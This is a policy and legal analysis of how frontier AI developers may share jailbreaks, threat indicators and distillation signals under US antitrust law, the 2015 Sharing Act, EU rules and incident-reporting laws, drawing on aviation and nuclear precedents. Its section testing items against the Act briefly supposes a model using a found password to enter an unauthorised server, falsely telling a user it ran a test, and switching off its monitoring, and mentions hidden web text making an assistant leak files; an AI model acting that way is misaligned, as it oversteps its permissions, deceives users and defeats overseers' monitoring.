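Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who fix prices or divide customers among themselves break it automatically. When competitors only exchange information, courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies can lose such a case even if they never agreed on a price. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told one another, on request, what they had recently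 charged particular customers, because it found that the exchange had stabilised prices.

The penalties make lawyers cautious. Criminal fines for a company can reach $100 million, and customers who overpaid can sue for three times their losses.

Exchanges of information between competitors cause most concern in markets like frontier AI, where a few companies sell similar products and each can react to what the others reveal. A rival can't learn what the sender will charge from a list of addresses used to attack a model. But a company that knows its competitor will release nothing until spring can compete less hard, by postponing its own model or keeping its prices up.

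It is harder to tell whether developers may share test results on an unreleased model. A high score on offensive hacking may also show that the model will be very good at programming, which customers pay for. The sender could report only that a model had crossed a danger threshold, without its name, score or release date. Rivals would then learn less about the product, but they would also have less information to help them test their own models.

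The law also limits what companies can do after an exchange. Company B can decide alone to retrain its filter. But if A and B agreed to hold back their models until both had better filters, they would be agreeing to restrict supply, and a safety motive might not be a valid defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's defense that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

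### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. They cited a letter from 2000 in which the Justice Department told an electricity industry research body that it did not intend to challenge a similar exchange.

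The statement describes how two agencies expect to use their discretion, and it does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The agencies have since withdrawn much of the guidance around it. In 2023 they withdrew policy statements on health care that included a "safety zone" for exchanging information, which lawyers in other industries had also relied on. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which the 2014 statement refers to. Neither withdrawal covered the 2014 statement, so it remains the agencies' most specific guidance on sharing information about cyber threats. It offers little help to developers who want to warn each other about what a model can do.

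### Competition law in Europe

All six members of the Forum do business in the European Union, so an exchange between two American companies may have to satisfy EU law too. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's highest court held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough to establish one.

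The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat exchanges about future prices, or about future product characteristics that matter to consumers, as among the most serious. A detailed account of an unreleased model's abilities could come close to the second kind. Companies can defend an exchange by showing that it brings benefits consumers share, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. A narrow exchange of jailbreaks should be easy to defend this way.

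The EU has no close equivalent of the American exemption. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily, but expects them to comply with competition rules when they do.

### What the 2015 Sharing Act protects

In the 2015 Sharing Act, Congress gave companies statutory protection in place of guidance. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for legislators, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), private companies may share information about cyber threats and defences with one another and with the federal government, and they incur no antitrust liability for taking part in sharing that the Act authorises.

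The Act protects two kinds of material, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) define an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

- malicious probing of a system for weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a security vulnerability
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker
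- malicious remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure.

A defensive measure is anything applied to a system, such as a filter, that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. The government's automated system for circulating indicators uses a narrower definition limited to technical signs of an attack, but the Act's protection is broader.

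The Act's use of the word "necessary" may limit what company A can safely share. The Act may protect sharing the wording of its jailbreak but not the dangerous answers the jailbreak produced, because company B doesn't need them.

| Protection | Effect | Who must receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| **Antitrust exemption** | Private companies may exchange indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes | Another company |
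| **Liability protection** | Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules | Another company or the government |
| **Exemption from public-records requests** | Agencies must withhold the material from people who request it under federal or state law | The government |
| **Limit on regulators' use** | Regulators may not use the material to take action against a company's lawful activities | The government |

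For now the first two protections matter most to the Forum's members. The others would become important if the Forum opened its channel to agencies.

The antitrust exemption applies only when companies are trying to protect a computer system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. The Act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. The exemption therefore would not cover a release schedule sent with a list of malicious addresses. Companies must also remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

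Federal agencies may use, keep or disclose what they receive only for purposes that the Act lists. The limit on regulators is meant to encourage candour, but authorities responsible for cybersecurity may still draw on shared indicators when they write rules for protecting computer systems. The limit also applies only to material that a company provides under the Act, so a regulator that learns the same facts from a mandatory report does not have to ignore them.

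Under the Act, a company that must report an attack under another law still has to do so, even if it has already sent the same indicators to an agency voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service describes the Act and a 2022 law on mandatory cyber incident reporting as working together. Sharing under the Act is voluntary, but the Service notes that Congress could require some companies, such as cloud providers or cybersecurity firms, to take part.

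### Four items tested against the definition

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. A model running on a company's servers is surely part of an "information system", so the omission does not exclude it. The problem is the definition of a security control, which covers measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. Many AI safeguards are meant to protect people outside the system, so they may not fit that definition.

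| Item | Does the Act cover it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **An attacker's network address** | Clearly, if the attacker targets a computer system | What the person at that address was trying to do |
| **A jailbreak** | Some clearly, others doubtfully | Whether a safety filter is a "security control" |
| **A test result on biological capability** | Probably not | Whether anything threatens a computer system |
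| **A model's unprompted misbehaviour** | Probably, if the model interferes with a computer system | Whether a threat needs a human attacker |

An address that someone uses to try to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a standard indicator of a cyber threat. If the person only asks a chatbot about pathogens, the address identifies a dangerous customer but perhaps not a cyber threat.

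Some jailbreaks are equally straightforward. Hidden text on a web page might make an AI assistant send a user's private files to a stranger, which defeats a control that protects confidentiality. There is also a strong case that the law covers a jailbreak that gets a model to write attack code. The U.S. Code defines a cybersecurity threat to include actions taken "on or through an information system", so an attack can go through the developer's system to reach a victim elsewhere.

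It is unclear whether a jailbreak that unlocks biological instructions meets the law's definition. On a narrow reading it does not, because the filter it defeats protects the public, and the developer's computers remain as secure as before. On a broad reading it does, because a system has lost its integrity if a user can make it break its operator's rules. The narrow reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about computer security. The definition also excludes actions that solely violate "a consumer term of service", which may describe typing a forbidden question into a chatbot. For both reasons, a careful lawyer would not rely on the broad reading alone.

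The test result is even harder to fit into the definition. If a model answers questions about viruses better than most specialists, it is working as built, and no one has attacked it or defeated a security control. The Act lets federal agencies use indicators to respond to threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but the material must first qualify as an indicator. A cyber test may produce something the Act covers, because any real software flaw the model finds is a security vulnerability, but the model's overall score is less clearly covered.

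The definition of a threat refers to an "action" and does not mention a human attacker, so it may cover misbehaviour by a model. If a model asked to fix a bug finds a password and uses it to enter a server it has no permission to use, that fits the definition reasonably well. A model that falsely tells its user it has run a test probably falls outside the definition, although other developers would want to know about it. A model that switches off the software monitoring it falls somewhere in between. The monitoring may be a security control, but if the developer set up the experiment to see whether this would happen, it is debatable whether the action was unauthorised.

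Companies may still share material that the Act does not cover, subject to ordinary antitrust law. A bare warning that a model has crossed a danger threshold would probably be legal in most cases, but the sender can't be as certain of that as under the Act. The sender also loses the Act's protection against other lawsuits, such as one from a user whose account details appeared in a warning.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, takes a similar view. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he would still like Congress to update them.

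### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. Congress has since extended it three times, each time in a government funding bill.

| Extension signed | New expiry date | Gap in protection beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | About six weeks |
| 3 February 2026 | 30 September 2026 | A few days |
| 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 | None |

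The bill that ended a government shutdown included the first extension. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the first lapse had alarmed federal officials and security experts, who feared that companies were telling the government less about attacks. The second lapse began on 30 January 2026 and ended when President Trump signed another funding bill, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026).

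It is not entirely clear how the Act treats sharing during the gaps. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), describes the February extension as retroactive to the original expiry date. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) says only that Congress changed the expiry date and left the definitions and conditions alone. The Act directly provides that information companies exchanged before a lapse stays protected.

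A funding bill extended the Act's expiry to 11 December, as ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* confirms. The House passed the bill by 370 votes to 48 and the Senate by 90 to 6. Trump signed it into law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants it to include an amendment stopping the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills that would extend the Act through the 2035 financial year. A House committee has unanimously approved another renewal bill, which would make some changes to the law. Roll Call reported in October that the full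 House had not voted on it.

On 2 November 2026 a coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress to act on legal protections for cyber threat sharing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Banks, utilities and others wanted the protections extended through 2035 as part of the annual defence authorisation bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

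On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a package that would keep the government open and might include the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that negotiators had not yet released the text. So it was unclear, eight days before the deadline, whether the package would renew the Act. Given the record so far, another short extension seems more likely than a ten-year one. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another funding stopgap as apparently inevitable, and the White House has suggested one lasting until 31 March.

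The lapses have probably done less damage than many feared. The first appears to have had a limited effect on data-sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Daniel has not seen "too much change" among companies that already share, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting. That could matter more for AI than for banking, because AI developers are still building their channels. Industry associations have also warned that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws, depends on the Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

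### Is distillation an attack or competition?

Adversarial distillation is a harder case under these rules than jailbreaks, because companies that warn one another about it are also protecting their sales. But a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts and several developers, so a pattern that looks harmless to one company may stand out when several compare what they have seen.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Forum. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in the article that Hindustan Times carried, that this sharing was still limited in April 2026 because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. They also said the companies would benefit from more clarity from the government. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

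The companies present distillation as a security threat. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated tactics to extract results despite OpenAI's efforts to stop it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly extracting its model's abilities. It argues that distilled models often lack the originals' safeguards, so a copy might help someone create a pathogen when the original would refuse. On this view, the signs of a distillation campaign are much like those of any other intrusion.

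American developers also have an obvious commercial interest in stopping unauthorised distillation. Most Chinese developers let anyone download and run their models, which makes the models cheaper to use than American ones. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers use on their own models and sometimes let customers use. A court might see three leading sellers cooperating against cheaper competitors, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

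The 2015 Sharing Act does not settle the matter. A distiller that uses stolen passwords, or false identities to get round a ban, is defeating controls on access. The developers can argue that it is also taking confidential abilities that they spent heavily to build. A customer that pays under its own name and trains on the answers has a better defence, because the system sent it what it asked for, and the customer may have broken only a contract.

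The exclusion for consumer terms of service may not apply to a company that buys access in bulk, because such a company usually signs business terms. The developers would still have to show that the customer made an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information. The U.S. Code does not specify whether learning from a model's answers counts as such an effort. Daniel told Roll Call that the Act should "absolutely" have definitions covering distillation attacks.

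The companies can have genuine security and commercial motives at the same time, so what they share probably matters more than why they share it. Sharing the timing of requests, the wording of repeated prompts or the way accounts avoid detection looks like ordinary threat intelligence. Sharing a list of named customers is riskier, because the Act expressly excludes exchanges of customer lists from its protection. An agreement that none of the three companies will serve a particular Chinese developer would be riskier still, since it could amount to a boycott. Each company can more safely decide that alone, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it blocked Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude.

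The strength of the security case also depends on how much of China's progress relies on distillation. The three companies had not shown this when Bloomberg reported, although they said that large-scale requests for data indicated how common the attempts were. If copying contributes little to dangerous abilities, the commercial explanation becomes more persuasive.

### What changed in 2026

Trump administration officials have signalled that they are open to helping companies share information about distillation, and the president's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI sharing centre partly for that purpose. Such a centre could organise the exchange, but setting one up would not by itself widen the antitrust exemption, because only Congress can grant an exemption from a statute. The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 could not widen it either.

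Congress renewed the 2015 Sharing Act twice in 2026 without adding AI to its definitions. In November House Republicans introduced four bills on AI and cybersecurity, but none would change what rivals may tell each other, judging by the descriptions in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One would create a board, without regulatory power, to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The others deal with securing AI agents on federal networks, recruiting specialists and confirming the Department of Homeland Security's role in protecting the IT industry.

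The companies could seek an answer without waiting for new legislation. The Justice Department issues business review letters, in which it says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The electricity industry's research body received a favourable one in 2000. The Forum's members could request a letter by describing exactly which signs of distillation they want to exchange. A favourable letter would not stop a private lawsuit or bind the European Commission, but the companies would know the department's view before expanding the exchange.

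## Why is sharing kept apart from mandatory reporting?

A company may withhold information from another developer if it expects that information to reach a regulator, even when antitrust law clearly allows the two to talk. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned against sharing arrangements that "inadvertently trigger reporting obligations". It argued that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to such obligations.

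The Forum did not name a law that has this effect or explain how one could. One possibility is a rule that makes a sharing body pass on whatever it receives. A warning to competitors could also show when a developer knew about a problem. If the law gives developers a fixed number of days to report an incident after learning of it, the warning might start that period and later serve as evidence that the report was late.

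### The argument, premise by premise

The case for separation has four premises:

1. Sharing is useful only if companies are candid, including about their own mistakes.
2. Companies become less candid when a disclosure can bring a penalty, a lawsuit or bad publicity.
3. Many useful warnings concern near misses, which fall below any legal threshold for reporting.
4. Other developers need technical detail, while an authority needs to hold someone accountable.

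If all this is true, companies need a channel for talking to one another that authorities can't use to punish them, alongside whatever reports the law requires.

Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, observed that people in aviation had long been willing to share information about accidents, equipment and other people's actions, but hesitated to describe their own errors, particularly to an authority that could discipline them. Reynard directed the confidential reporting system that NASA, the US space agency, runs for aviation workers, so he had reason to favour this view, but it probably applies to AI companies too. A developer has less to lose by passing on an attacker's address than by admitting that its own staff let the attacker in by switching off a filter.

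Fear of government is only one reason firms hold back information. The Forum also mentions competitive disadvantage, and keeping regulators out does not stop a rival from exploiting what a firm shares.

Near misses are valuable partly because they are so common. Accidents are rare, Reynard noted, and the pilots often don't survive to explain what happened. But lawmakers decide which near misses must be reported. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires airlines to tell the government immediately about some of them, such as a runway incursion that forces a crew to act at once to avoid a collision.

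The first details the same regulations require are the aircraft's registration, the names of its owner, operator and pilot, and the number of dead and injured. NASA removes names and tries to learn why someone made a mistake. But an accident investigator also needs technical detail, so the same document could often serve both purposes. The case for separation therefore depends mostly on what an authority may do with the document.

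### What one company's silence costs the others

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that one of the Forum's six members discovers a jailbreak, and that knowing about it is worth 10 to each of the other five, or 50 in total. If the finder shares it, the others will send back information worth 4. But the finder believes there is a 10 per cent chance that sharing will lead to a penalty of 100, an expected loss of 10. It would lose 6 on average by sharing, so it stays silent, and the others miss out on information worth 50.

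A protected channel removes the expected penalty, so the finder now gains 4 by sharing. The protection doesn't have to be perfect, because the finder would still gain as long as the chance of a penalty stayed below 4 per cent.

| Situation | Return to the finder | Expected cost to the finder | Net result of sharing | What the finder does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4 | 10 (penalty) | −6 | Stays silent |
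| Protected channel | 4 | 0 | +4 | Shares |
| Protected channel, but others share with everyone anyway | 0 | 1 (staff time) | −1 | Stays silent |

The last row shows a problem that protection can't fix. The return of 4 depends on the other companies rewarding those that contribute. If they send their warnings to every member regardless, the finder gains nothing by contributing, and even a small amount of work, such as an afternoon of an engineer's time, is enough to deter the finder.

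If all six companies have a finding of this kind and share it, each receives 50 and spends 1, for a gain of 49. A company that withholds its finding while the others share gains 50. Every company can reason this way, and if they all withhold, none of them receives anything.

Economists described this problem soon after the first ISACs opened. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) showed with a mathematical model that firms that share information can reach the same level of security for less money. But Gordon and colleagues concluded that without suitable incentives, each firm will try to free-ride on the others' security spending and refuse to share what it knows. Firms then invest too little in security, even when no regulator threatens to punish them.

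A model published two years later, in Gal-Or and Ghose's *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, is more encouraging for AI developers. In it, sharing is more valuable where firms sell close substitutes, as frontier developers do. Sharing and security spending also reinforce each other, whereas in the earlier model firms that share spend less on security. Both papers derive their results from assumptions about how firms behave, so neither shows what the Forum's members actually do.

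The Forum could reduce free-riding by giving members access in proportion to what they contribute. It would then have to judge the quality of each contribution, because a company could otherwise earn access by submitting hundreds of trivial jailbreaks.

The 10 per cent in the worked example is the extra risk that sharing creates. If the company must report the event to an authority anyway, telling its competitors may add little risk, and it might share without any protection. A well-enforced duty to report could therefore make companies more willing to talk about serious events. Protection is more useful for findings that the law doesn't require anyone to report.

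### How aviation came to need two channels

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

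The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. The FAA promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them, and offered to waive discipline in most cases. Reynard wrote that many in the industry still distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could punish them. The FAA asked NASA, which had no power to enforce aviation rules, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

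This is better evidence for separation than anything the AI companies have offered, because a regulator gave up control of its own programme. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' and aircraft owners' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting and using the scheme. But the FAA made the change after only a few months, and Reynard gave no count of reports from that period, so it is hard to tell how much NASA's involvement helped.

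A pilot who reports to NASA fills in a form with their name on a detachable strip. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot to clarify what happened. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing. It removes other identifying details and eventually destroys the original report. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts whoever can correct it.

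Alongside this system, aircraft operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, so aviation separates investigation from enforcement too.

| | Confidential report to NASA | Mandatory notice to the NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sends it** | Any person | The aircraft's operator |
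| **What it covers** | Safety problems other than accidents and crimes | Accidents and listed serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire |
| **Deadline** | None, but 10 days to qualify for the FAA's waiver | Immediately, with a written report within 10 days of an accident |
| **Names** | NASA removes them | The notice includes the owner, operator and pilot |

### What immunity covers, and what it doesn't

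Reynard distinguished between two kinds of immunity. Use immunity means the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement. Transactional immunity means the person who reports an event escapes punishment for it, even if the FAA learns of it from another source.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. The agency promises not to seek reports from NASA, and says that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. It may still find that a pilot broke the rules, on the basis of radar data for example, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions are met:

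- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.

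These exceptions address the objection that a company could share information through a protected channel instead of reporting it as the law requires. A pilot who sends NASA a form must still file every report that other rules require, and a company that shares information under the 2015 Sharing Act must similarly still file its required reports. If an airliner enters a runway by mistake and forces another crew to brake hard, the airline has to notify the NTSB, and the captain can separately tell NASA that a confusing sign was to blame. The FAA can investigate using the control tower's recordings, but not the captain's form.

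Airlines have their own reporting programmes under FAA policy, which also protect the report more than the event it describes. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, an employer or the FAA may not begin disciplinary action based on an employee's report, but may act on other evidence.

The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, the same year it wrote use immunity into its regulations. Reynard thought the original, broader waiver would eventually have ended the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce the rules effectively. He thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but that use immunity was essential.

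For AI companies, use immunity would cover much of what the Forum wants. A developer could tell its rivals that a filter had failed without the regulator being able to use that warning as evidence against it. The regulator could still bring a case based on the company's logs. Transactional immunity would be harder to justify, because the penalty of 100 in the worked example may punish a real breach. Removing the penalty would help the other five companies but might also make every company less careful.

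### Two million reports and a collision

In its first three months, NASA's system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts, according to Billings, a NASA researcher. Officials and others replied to 108 of the alerts and were taking action on 70. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives 106,087 reports for 2023. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and was generally getting over 10,000 a month.

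The totals show that people use the system, but not how candid they are. Pilots have a selfish reason to file, because a dated strip may let them keep their certificate, and airlines can forward reports from their own programmes automatically. Reynard offered better evidence of candour, noting that NASA could find admitted human errors in more than 70 per cent of the first 297,000 reports. NASA concedes that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

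Most reports lead to nothing visible. Fewer than 20 per cent reach the searchable database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, and NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. A sharing body for AI would need staff to sort reports in this way, or its members might soon stop reading what it sent them.

NASA can't make anyone act on an alert, and the FAA has ignored warnings. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that several reporting systems already held accounts of close calls between helicopters and airplanes there, some involving the same runway approach. FAA data showed 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025.

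The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. The FAA had the information and did too little with it, so a confidential channel had not kept it ignorant. This weakens the claim that giving regulators more information would be enough to prevent accidents, though it doesn't justify giving them less.

The investigation also supports the premise about candour, although here the pressure came from an employer rather than a regulator. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the board heard that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made a facility look bad. An AI engineer might face similar pressure from a manager who doesn't want competitors to hear about a failed safeguard. The Forum's agreement protects companies, which decide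 what to share. NASA accepts reports from individuals, so an employer can't stop a report simply by declining to send it.

### The nuclear industry's own institute

The Forum resembles the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) more than it resembles NASA. American nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It collects accounts of equipment failures and mistakes at nuclear plants, works out which ones matter to other plants and circulates the lessons. The operators must also send Licensee Event Reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses their plants.

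Information sharing and mandatory reporting are legally separate but closely connected in practice. In an early agreement with INPO and another industry body, the NRC promised to help build a shared base of information on how reactors were running and to eliminate duplicate reporting. It also agreed to consult the two bodies before seeking significant changes to the mandatory reports. The agreement was not meant to diminish anyone's authority, but it gave the industry an early say in what it would have to disclose.

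In the early 1980s the NRC endorsed INPO's network for sharing significant events and encouraged operators to participate fully. It reasoned that the network would spare each plant from hiring a large staff to review the whole industry's reports. The regulator relied on this private channel to spread lessons it wanted every plant to learn. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) continued the exchange of experience and data and extended it to security. The commission kept its legal responsibility for licensing and regulation.

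Tom Walsh, co-chair of a citizens' group called Retire Nine Mile One, complained that the arrangement had made an industry group the industry's watchdog and eliminated the public scrutiny of nuclear plants that the law guaranteed. He had a point about public scrutiny. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from another campaign group. It ruled that agencies may keep commercial information confidential if a company volunteers it and wouldn't normally publish it.

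But the NRC itself could read those reports, even though the public could not. The court accepted that companies might stop volunteering information if they expected it to be published. The Forum's agreement covers only exchanges among its members, so it does not give government even that much access, though many developers have separate voluntary channels to government.

### What carries over to AI

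NASA was neutral because it could not punish airlines and did not compete with them. The Forum can't punish anyone either, but its members' representatives sit on its board, so a member that admits a failure to the Forum is also admitting it to its competitors. Adding a neutral recipient, such as a government laboratory with no enforcement powers, could help if companies fear each other more than they fear regulators. But it would also slow sharing, and the laboratory would have to guard a collection of working jailbreaks.

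Strong regulators back both older systems. The FAA can take away a pilot's livelihood, so its promise not to do so gives pilots a reason to report. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, which gives operators a reason to fix problems that INPO finds before the commission does. No US agency licenses frontier models, so developers have less to fear from disclosing a problem and less to lose if they ignore a warning.

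This weakens the case for special protection. If the possible penalty in the worked example were 10 instead of 100, the expected cost of sharing would be 1, and the company would share without a protected channel. Lawsuits and bad publicity could still deter it, but separating sharing from mandatory reporting doesn't protect a company from either unless the law also limits who may see or use the material. Stricter AI laws would raise the penalties and strengthen the case for protection.

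Secrecy is harder to relax in AI than in aviation. NASA can publish a pilot's account of a mistake because it helps other pilots and endangers nobody, whereas publishing a working jailbreak would also help attackers. A sharing body could instead publish the number of warnings it handles, the kinds of failure they describe and how long companies take to fix the failures. It would have to group the figures carefully, since with six members even an unnamed case might be easy to trace.

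### An argument that suits the companies

The Forum's members would benefit from rules that limit what they must tell governments, so their argument deserves close scrutiny. The FAA's experience independently supports keeping voluntary disclosures out of enforcement. It offers little evidence for or against the Forum's advice that laws on mandatory reporting should define reportable incidents precisely and set deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis.

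The Forum argues that overly broad reporting criteria would bury serious cases under minor ones, and that vague criteria would lead companies to report inconsistently. Aviation's mandatory rules show that criteria can be precise. They list a dozen types of serious incident, from an in-flight fire to the failure of more than half of a cockpit's displays. The Forum generally prefers voluntary channels for near misses, but the aviation list includes some. An AI law could also name particular near misses, such as a model gaining access to an outside computer system without permission, even if nobody was harmed.

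The Forum worries that if reporting deadlines are too short, companies will either guess at an incident's cause or take on an unrealistic burden. Aviation deals with this by asking for less at first. The operator immediately gives the NTSB the basic facts it knows, and has 10 days after an accident to file a written report. Crew members then describe events as they appeared to them, and the NTSB looks for the cause. An AI developer could likewise send a short notice within hours without explaining why its model misbehaved.

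A law could combine such a duty with protection for voluntary sharing. If a company warned its rivals about a jailbreak, the authority could not use the warning as evidence or treat sending it as a reportable event. If users had obtained dangerous instructions, the company would still have to report this on time, whatever it had told its rivals. The sharing body could also send the authority regular summaries with company names removed, so that the authority could spot a failure affecting several developers even if each case fell below the reporting threshold.

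Companies might still try to classify a serious event as a near miss to keep it in the protected channel. A regulator that could inspect their logs might catch them. A financial penalty for concealing a reportable event would make this riskier, especially if it exceeded the penalty for the event itself.

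## What must developers report to governments, and where do the two channels meet?

Congress has not required frontier developers to report AI incidents, so their main reporting duties come from California, New York and the European Union. A federal rule on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure would cover some of the same events, but it isn't final.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice | US: critical-infrastructure rule |
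|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Under White House review in November 2026 |
| **Trigger** | Any of four "critical safety incidents" | The same four | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments |
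| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | CISA |
| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public-records requests, but officials may pass reports on | At least the state's general exemption for trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests, with limits on use by regulators |
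| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Subpoena, then enforcement in court |

### A high threshold in two states

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any of the following:

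- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

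A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first three items require actual harm. If thieves copied a model's weights and hurt nobody, the developer would probably have nothing to report. An unused jailbreak or a worrying test result also falls below the threshold, so California leaves most of what the Forum's members exchange to voluntary channels.

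The report can be short. A developer gives the date of the incident, its reasons for thinking the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later, so it can file on time even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

Every frontier developer has this duty, but the fine applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

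Developers and members of the public can report confidentially through a portal linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Officials may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. That list does not include other developers, so if a company reports a dangerous failure to California, its competitors would still need to hear of it through the Forum or some other route. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual summary without company names, which will be too general to help an engineer repair a filter.

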